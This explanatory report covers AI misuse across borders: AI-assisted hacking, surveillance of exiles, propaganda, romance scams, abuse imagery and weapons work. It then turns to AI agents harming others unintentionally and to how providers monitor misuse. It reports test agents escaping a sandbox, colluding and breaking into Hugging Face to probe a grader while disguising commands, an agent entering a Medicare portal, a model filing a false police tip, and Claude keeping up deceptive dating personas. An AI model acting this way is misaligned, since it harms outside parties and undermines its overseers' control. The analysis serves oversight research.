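On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that hackers were combining programs like ARTEX with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of attack, and it thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. It also said these programs are easy to detect because they generate a lot of suspicious traffic, though future ones may be stealthier.

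Neither Martin nor Johnson gives a figure for the rise. Three weeks before the warning, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more flaws with AI, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in hackers exploiting flaws. The two accounts are compatible because AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays the same, if hackers switch to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

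On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that hackers had conducted AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, against targets that included government and law enforcement. Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI. It does not mean that the hackers had unusually powerful models.

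Skinner points out that the FBI did not say who was responsible or which American agencies the hackers had targeted. It published a long list of internet addresses that hackers had used, but cautioned that some may belong to rented machines that later pass to innocent customers. An address in a particular country is therefore poor evidence that the hacker was there. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but that word is too vague to give a count.

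Reuters asked 16 security companies how their caseloads had changed. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that breaches had increased by between 30% and 100%, and that some of the companies were turning victims away. Kobie opens by saying that breaches have doubled, which is only the top of that range. The companies blamed AI, but an increase in breaches does not by itself show what caused it. The companies also sell protection against attacks, and 16 of them cannot represent the whole industry.

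### What a count of attacks can show

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), the most systematic public count, is a database of published reports of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that AI was used. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 reports, 177 of them from 2026. It covers break-ins as well as fraud with cloned voices and faked video calls.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself | Share |
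|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Of the 289 reports in the database, 146 have a "confirmed" grade, which means that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that the attackers used AI and had evidence such as recovered prompts. Another 110 have a "strong" grade, typically because a security company inferred the use of AI from traces in the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected cases.

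Only 57 of the 289 confirmed reports, about one in five, have two or more independent publishers. A case that only Anthropic has described can receive the top grade, because the provider's own records count as sufficient evidence. This is reasonable, since nobody else may have those records, but it means that many confirmed cases depend on one company's honesty and judgement.

The number of reports could also rise without any increase in attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that hackers carried out 2,000 AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and another 2,000 in 2026. If investigators noticed and published 4% of the attacks in 2025 and just under 9% in 2026, the database would hold 80 reports for 2025 and 177 for 2026. Investigators have had good reason to look harder, and a single report like Anthropic's can add several cases.

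Extra publicity is a weaker explanation for the growing share of attacks in which AI did some of the work, because it should bring in simple cases too. But publishers prefer striking cases, and Anthropic says it selected for novelty. The NCSC's observations and the Reuters survey make a real increase likely, since they draw on reports from victims and on security companies' caseloads. None of these sources can establish how large the increase is.

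The database also can't be used to compare amounts of harm, because it counts each operation once. A failed attempt to fool one employee with a cloned voice counts as much as a theft from thousands of companies.

Many attacks are probably missing altogether. Some victims never discover a break-in, and others keep it quiet, as the Commission did for four weeks. Even a victim who goes public may not know that the hacker used AI. The database names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases. No provider has a record of an attack run on a downloaded model, and such an attack may look like any other.

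## What other misuse of AI has crossed borders?

Much other misuse of AI requires no hacking, only public posts, a messaging app or an advertisement. A government can monitor its critics abroad through what they publish, and a fraudster can meet strangers through a dating app. Most of the evidence again comes from the companies whose models were misused. It is stronger on what users asked a model to do than on what happened to the people they targeted.

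### Governments watching and harassing exiles

Researchers use the term transnational repression for a state's efforts to threaten, watch or attack its critics in other countries. The practice is much older than AI. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025) cites figures from Freedom House, an American organisation that studies political rights, showing that 48 states physically targeted people in 103 other countries between 2014 and 2024.

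Governments also put pressure on exiles' families at home. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* describes investigative journalists' interviews with 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries. Half had relatives in China whom the authorities had interrogated or intimidated, often within hours of the exile joining a protest abroad. To act that fast, officials need to know who the protesters and their relatives are. Neither set of figures concerns AI, but some officials now use AI to gather this kind of information.

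Anthropic describes users linked to a local state security bureau in China who had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups overseas. They asked Claude for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of venues in Turkey that hosted cultural events for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The bureau then wrote up its method as a manual. Anthropic also reports two other cases linked to Chinese police, and acknowledges that in one of the three, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

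Another user, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, wanted information about Uyghur fighters who had joined Syria's new army. China considers their units terrorist groups. The user had already used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude sorted the messages and helped pick out people who might be open to an approach, for instance because they were short of money. The user particularly noted those with family still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure. Claude then helped write messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The user offered some people payment for information.

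Some of the user's work was ordinary espionage against an armed group, but the user also monitored Uyghur journalists abroad and planned to have many accounts report them to social networks at once. Claude refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. It does not report that anyone agreed to become an informant.

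A second company, OpenAI, has found similar activity. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who edited progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. The operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026), the operators posed as US immigration officials and told a US-based dissident that their public statements had broken the law. They also used forged US county court documents to try to get dissidents' social media accounts taken down.

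Someone writing progress reports has reasons to exaggerate, but OpenAI did find online activity consistent with some of the tactics. The operators also ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on their own computers. The campaign relied heavily on other tools, and OpenAI learned about it because one participant used ChatGPT for the paperwork.

### What the Citizen Lab researchers concluded

In October 2026, three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to activists and journalists, analysed Anthropic's surveillance cases. Their paper, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026), finds that AI can replace some of the linguists, trained analysts and software engineers this work used to require. For example, the user who recruited in Arabic did not know the language. Anthropic also describes a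 Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Even if governments target the same groups, lower costs could let them watch minor figures within those groups whom they would once have ignored. The religious affairs unit's targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens.

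Pundyk and colleagues caution that Anthropic's cases do not show that the surveillance led to physical attacks. Someone could use the route of a march to plan an assault, but also to photograph the crowd or write a daily briefing. The researchers add that the cases cover only what one company could detect over a short period.

*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), by the anoni.net community, recommends, among other things, notifying the people under surveillance. Google and Apple already warn customers targeted by state-backed hackers, but an exile profiled with Claude may never have used it, so Anthropic may have no way to reach them. The paper therefore suggests warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members understand.

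They also want AI companies to preserve evidence and to treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat. They argue that companies should look for users who combine monitoring social media, working out where people are, profiling their weaknesses and guessing their politics, rather than rely on catching obvious keywords. The anoni.net community had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November.

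A community warning could itself do some harm. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, people who had faced digital threats described fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or given up activism. A vague notice that someone is watching Uyghurs in Turkey might have the same effects without helping anyone protect themselves. A notice that named the venues and dates would be more useful.

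### Foreign propaganda

Propaganda is easier for outsiders to check than surveillance because it has to appear in public. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, most of them aimed at audiences abroad, and rates nearly all of them on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation's content spreads. Content in Category One stays within one community on one platform. Anthropic rated none of the operations above Category Four. Even a high rating would not prove that the content changed anyone's mind.

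Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. More than 300 fake accounts on X promoted the sites, but the operation had almost no audience. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the sites' political slant changed to suit whoever was paying. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

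Most of the articles drew little visible reaction from real readers, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two. Anthropic could not identify the customers and found no sign that a government was directing the work. It linked the sites to the agency partly through shared hosting and account records, but other researchers can examine the sites.

The operation that Anthropic rated highest, at Category Four, used a radio station. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts every day, though Anthropic gives no listening figures. Anthropic calls the operation Russian state-directed. Its investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that follows the Russian mercenary company Wagner and found that Wagner created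 and paid for the station in 2017. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and Claude refused.

The station had been on air for years before anyone used Claude to write for it, so AI did not create its audience. OpenAI saw something similar in posts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on social media. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks this was mostly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular than others.

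A refusal by one model may not stop a campaign either. The ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked the model to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user's later progress reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### Fraud

Romance scams depend on long conversations, which used to limit how many victims one scammer could handle. An app studio in China got around this limit by using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these profiles, which Claude used to talk to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per user.

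The studio advertised the service as fully human. It mixed in real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and follow users on social media. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more. The studio instructed the AI characters never to admit they were AI, and its software tracked which users had begun to suspect this.

No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion or role-playing app. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm, including when users revealed a serious illness or acute distress, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic closed the accounts and told Apple, Google and other AI companies what it had found. Anthropic's figures for messages and users come from its own systems and are probably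 reliable. It gives no figure for money lost, and many of the 25,000 may have paid nothing.

OpenAI found a scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating agency. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men and sent them to Telegram, where human scammers using ChatGPT took over. They persuaded the men to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of early 2026 it was closer to $1,200.

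The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between their Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. OpenAI estimates that they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. That estimate is based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify.

The evidence is somewhat better for a scam that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators, also very likely in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the money for a fee, and impersonated the FBI's internet crime centre. The FBI and at least one real law firm issued public warnings about the scam, so OpenAI is not the only source for its existence.

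### AI-made sexual abuse material

The Grok images came from one well-known provider, but much AI-made child sexual abuse material has no obvious source. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds such material online and works to get it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The monthly average therefore nearly tripled, from about 376 to about 1,052. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, and some images showed children under two.

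The count excludes video, which has also been increasing, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). It also depends on where analysts look and what people report to them, so it is a minimum for the material in circulation. Some of the increase could come from better searching.

Children are also reporting more sexual images of themselves that they believe someone has faked or altered. A British service that helps children get sexual images removed had received 420 such reports in 2026 by early October, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

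In Britain the images are illegal, and so is adapting an AI model to make them, which is punishable by up to five years in prison. The IWF has called on the European Union to act as well.

In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in Operation Cumberland, an investigation into AI-generated abuse material. Danish police led the operation, which involved 19 countries. The main suspect, a Dane arrested the previous November, was accused of making the material and distributing it through an online platform. Users around the world paid a token sum for a password. Investigators had identified 273 suspects by the time of the announcement. Europol said a lack of national laws on AI-generated material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

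The operation shows that cooperation can work when suspects use the same platform, because police who take control of it can look for its customers.

### Weapons and biology

Attempts to use AI to build weapons are much easier to document than any resulting gain in capability. A model may answer every question without bringing the user any closer to a working weapon than textbooks and colleagues would have. As with the hacking cases, proving a gain would require a comparison with people working without AI, or at least a working device that its makers could not have built without it. None of Anthropic's published cases includes either.

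Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and hoped eventually to build a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through, partly because the members hid their purpose and spread the work over many sessions. They test-fired one guided rocket and within hours were asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed.

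Claude probably saved this group a good deal of programming by doing work that would otherwise have needed software engineers. But Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a usable weapon. Banning the accounts did not take away what the group had already made, including simulation software that works without Claude.

In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably freelancers, designed a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets and detonate without a person's approval. They trained its image recognition on footage of the fighting in Ukraine. They tested the software in simulations and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the drones were used in combat. The team claimed to have funding from Russian state bodies, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

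Anthropic has also tested its models on simulated weapons tasks and found that the models are steadily improving. These tests measure what a model can do under test conditions, so they cannot establish how much the people in Yemen or Russia gained.

The biological cases are even harder to interpret, because the same research can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It withholds their names, their countries and the technical details. This protects people who may be innocent and keeps dangerous information private, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the account.

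In one case, a researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan work on a virus that could threaten people. Safeguards on the stronger models blocked the subject, so the researcher had to use Anthropic's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a customer of an access reseller had a much newer model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. This saved time, but faster drafting does not give a laboratory any new ability.

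A different reseller served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the service so that biology questions Claude was likely to refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

To see how common such work was, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not regard its cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. It considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous research, but it says the evidence is no longer certain for its current models.

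### Where the developer, the user and the victim were

| Case | Developer of the AI model | User | People targeted or harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings on protests abroad | United States | China | Canada, Turkey and elsewhere |
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghur fighters | United States | China | Syria |
| Impersonation of immigration officials | United States and China | China | United States |
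| Fake local news websites | United States | France | Mainly the United States, Brazil, France and Congo |
| Radio Lengo Songo | United States | Central African Republic, under Russian direction | Central African Republic |
| Fake dating apps | United States and others | China | United States |
| Fake dating agency | United States | Very likely Cambodia | Indonesia |
| Abuse material in Operation Cumberland | Not known | Denmark (main suspect) | Not known; customers in many countries |
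| Guided rockets | United States | Yemen | No known victims |
| Biological research | United States | Withheld | No known victims |

Most cases in the table involve American developers because two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published most of them. The table doesn't show that people misuse American models more than others, since a scammer who used only a downloaded Chinese model would not appear in either company's records.

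In three of the cases, the users and their victims were in different countries. Canada had marchers to protect but no authority over the Chinese bureau or Anthropic. Indonesia had victims to protect but no authority over the scammers in Cambodia or the provider in California. The provider and the victims of the fake dating apps were in the United States, but the studio was in China. Operation Cumberland is the only case in the table with reported arrests, and its main suspect lived in the country whose police led the investigation.

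## Can AI agents cause harm abroad when nobody intends it?

An AI agent can break into another organisation's computers while doing a job its owner considers routine, with no hacker directing it. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures, then got into a non-public part of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands and copied internal files and login details. This is OpenAI's account, as set out in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

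Developers want agents to keep trying when something doesn't work, but an agent trained to persist may also work around a restriction it should have respected. If it has internet access, or finds a way to get it, the workaround may involve somebody else's computers, which it can reach as easily in another country as in the next building.

These cases are harder to handle because no criminal is involved. A provider that watches for suspicious customers may not look closely at its own researchers, who have an honest reason for running the agent. To the victim, the incident looks like an ordinary break-in, so they will probably search for a hacker. Even when the company that ran the agent is known, most hacking laws would not cover it, because they apply only to people who meant to break in.

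### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out through flaws in a software service inside the sandbox, then used login details exposed on the internet to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

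- **May:** Agents stuck on impossible training tasks began leaving one another messages, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to the hacking tests. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them.
- **5 July:** The agents overloaded the software service, which set off another alert. Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the service, took it offline and blocked the flaws they had found. The tests resumed two days later.
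- **8 July:** Agents found a new way onto the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.
- **19 July:** An alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents attacking its internal systems.
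- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

Hugging Face therefore detected the attack before OpenAI did, but OpenAI did not tell it who was behind the attack until nine days after the break-in began. By then, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but could not tell from that alone whether OpenAI's agents were responsible or a hacker had taken over the server.

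METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a fault in the test made impossible to complete. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that a grader would check their methods. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get past.

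No person intended the attack, but it was not an accident in the way a software crash is. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they still took part.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. They did not examine how the company had responded, so they did not verify the dates OpenAI gave for the internal alerts.

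OpenAI's alarms worked, but on 27 June people who could have stopped the tests reviewed the evidence and let them continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages. OpenAI lacked someone to read those messages and connect the warnings from May, June and July. OpenAI contends that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, but the test models ran without them. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the records it assessed. All the disguises were small-scale, but they mean a company can't rely only on records its agents can alter.

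OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so this case mainly shows how cross-border harm could arise. The agents could have used the same method to enter a company abroad.

### The Medicare website

The Australian case did cross a border. The agent entered the Medicare website on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older activity. OpenAI emailed a public inbox of the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent entered the site.

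The delays continued in Australia. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, informed the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its early findings.

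OpenAI says its agents also retrieved material from three other Australian bodies, which deal with crime statistics and health, but did not access individual records at any of the four. Nobody has independently confirmed this.

It is also uncertain how much of a break-in the Medicare episode was. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, found from archived versions of the site that it had allowed guest access since March 2025, so the agent may partly have been following the site's own instructions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was "still unclear" whether the episode was a hack. OpenAI later said that the model ran commands and retrieved login details, which suggests something more serious, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has released the agent's logs.

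Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been checking whether its research agents stayed within their permitted access. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and urgently alerted staff, but the company is assessing its own tools on a case it already knew about.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

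On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to write that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

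Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam only after Anthropic alerted them, and that it had never reached them through the website. The spam marking prevented a false lead, but also meant that nobody had a reason to ask where the tip came from. Because no one acted on it, the OECD would probably class the event as a hazard.

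| Case | Agents acted (2026) | Developer found out | Developer told those affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Medicare website | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

Hugging Face got an answer sooner partly because it had already detected the break-in and could compare evidence with OpenAI. The Australian agency and the Philadelphia police depended on the developer to tell them.

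Anthropic's report also covers more technical cases. One model ran commands on a university's server after it failed to reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. Another queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while working on a researcher's statistics project. Anthropic says that the effects were minimal and that, as far as it knows, none of the cases involved customer data.

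These cases complicate a reassurance Anthropic gave in September. After its models had attacked outside systems during security exercises, the company wrote that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases were milder, but some, like the Medicare case, began with ordinary research.

Nobody at Anthropic was checking the forms before the agent sent them. The company has since cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it is confident in its monitoring. It has also built tools that blocked every reported case when it tried them, though that doesn't show how well they would handle a new one. Another tool, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person.

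The government websites in Anthropic's report were American, but the false tip is another example of how harm could cross a border, since an agent sent to random webpages could presumably have reached a police form in another country.

### Who is liable?

Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent with a crime. They would need a person or company with the state of mind that the law requires, and for hacking that is usually intent. The Budapest Convention, for example, requires its members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to a computer. The OpenAI staff who let the tests continue on 27 June knew that agents were misbehaving inside the company's systems, but the attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later.

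A civil court can instead ask whether the company took enough care. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month. The warnings from May to early July support that argument. OpenAI can reply that it blocked the flaws it had found and that the agents then used one nobody knew about.

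Liability is harder to assign when one organisation builds a model and another runs it. Liu and Gold describe a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, in which an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. The institute had deliberately lowered the model's safeguards. If those people had suffered a loss, they might have had a claim against Anthropic, an American company, or the British institute, or both.

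In November, Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The results may include mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is liable for a bribe paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. A similar rule for AI would let a court convict a company without proving that anyone intended a break-in. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would still have to find a way to collect fines from companies abroad, though OpenAI wants to keep Australia's trust and agreed to have a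 senior executive appear before its parliament.

Heavier penalties could discourage companies from looking for past incidents or admitting to them. OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching its own records, and METR acknowledges that harsh findings might make developers less willing to invite outside investigators. But if disclosure depends on goodwill, companies may not come forward promptly. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

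The European Union may be the next to act. TNW reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

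Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these tests, because it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never meant to release. It fits Claude Haiku 4.5 much less well, because Anthropic had been selling that model since October 2025. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase as a planned trial outside the laboratory. A sandbox test that reached real servers by mistake doesn't clearly fit either category. Even if the exemption applies, other EU laws, such as those on data protection, would still apply.

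## What can the company running a model detect, and what does it miss?

The provider can usually read what people ask its model to do, but its methods of catching misuse work best against someone who uses one account, in their own name, with one company's model. Someone who steals another customer's access or buys it from a middleman is much harder to catch.

### From sign-up to a call to the police

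Monitoring starts with checking who users are and where they are. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, for example, so they try to turn away users there. Anthropic also asks some users to prove their identity when it sees warning signs, such as resold access, and bans those who fail. Determined users can often get past these checks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda groups, both of which reached ChatGPT by hiding their location.

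Programs called classifiers then score each request, and often the reply, for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Staff investigated and found the reseller that was serving dozens of life scientists.

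Classifiers are less reliable when the same words could serve a good or a bad purpose. Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, work that might lead to painkillers or to weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier, built to stop novices from making known weapons, let most of it through. Anthropic concluded that in such technical fields it also needs to know who the user is and where they work.

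When staff find a suspicious account, they look for others belonging to the same person or group. Anthropic linked one account to a set it had already banned because they had all connected through the same intermediary computers. The evidence can also come from outside the company. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send deceptive emails to hacking targets. Some links are inconclusive, however. OpenAI found that one of the Chinese propaganda groups had reused images from an earlier operation but did not treat this as proof that the same people ran both.

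People usually make the most serious decisions, such as whether to call the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that they did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account the attacker had used.

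The software had flagged the account months before the shooting. OpenAI failed to link the second account to it, but the main dispute is about how much evidence the company should need before it involves the police. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. O'Leary writes that the company would report the same account today, and promises a direct contact for Canadian police. With a lower threshold, police will also visit the homes of more people who were never going to hurt anyone, and OpenAI has said that an unannounced visit can distress a young person.

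A banned user can come back with a new account. Anthropic banned the life scientists' reseller, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' locations, and told the authorities and other AI companies what it had found. The reseller still returned within weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate screening system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and its software flags 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

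Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to people misusing its model. Software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts would also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right. At 15 minutes each, checking every alarm would take staff about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

Now suppose the provider adds a second check, which keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. This leaves 81 malicious accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are right. One person could review them in a little over a week. However, the provider now misses 19 malicious accounts instead of 10. It also still needs people to review the alarms, because automatically banning all 181 accounts would shut out more innocent customers than malicious ones.

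The second check has to use new information, such as the account's history. If it only reread the same messages in the same way, it would tend to repeat the first check's mistakes, and most of the 10,000 false alarms would remain.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common misuse is. With 1,000 malicious accounts among the 10 million, the same two checks would leave 810 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 89% would be correct. A provider can therefore raise this share by concentrating on groups of accounts it already has some reason to suspect.

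A provider does not know what share of malicious accounts its software catches. Staff can count the false alarms they review, but they rarely learn about malicious accounts that nobody flagged. The provider can pay testers to try to misuse its models and count how many go undetected, though testers may not behave like real criminals.

### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

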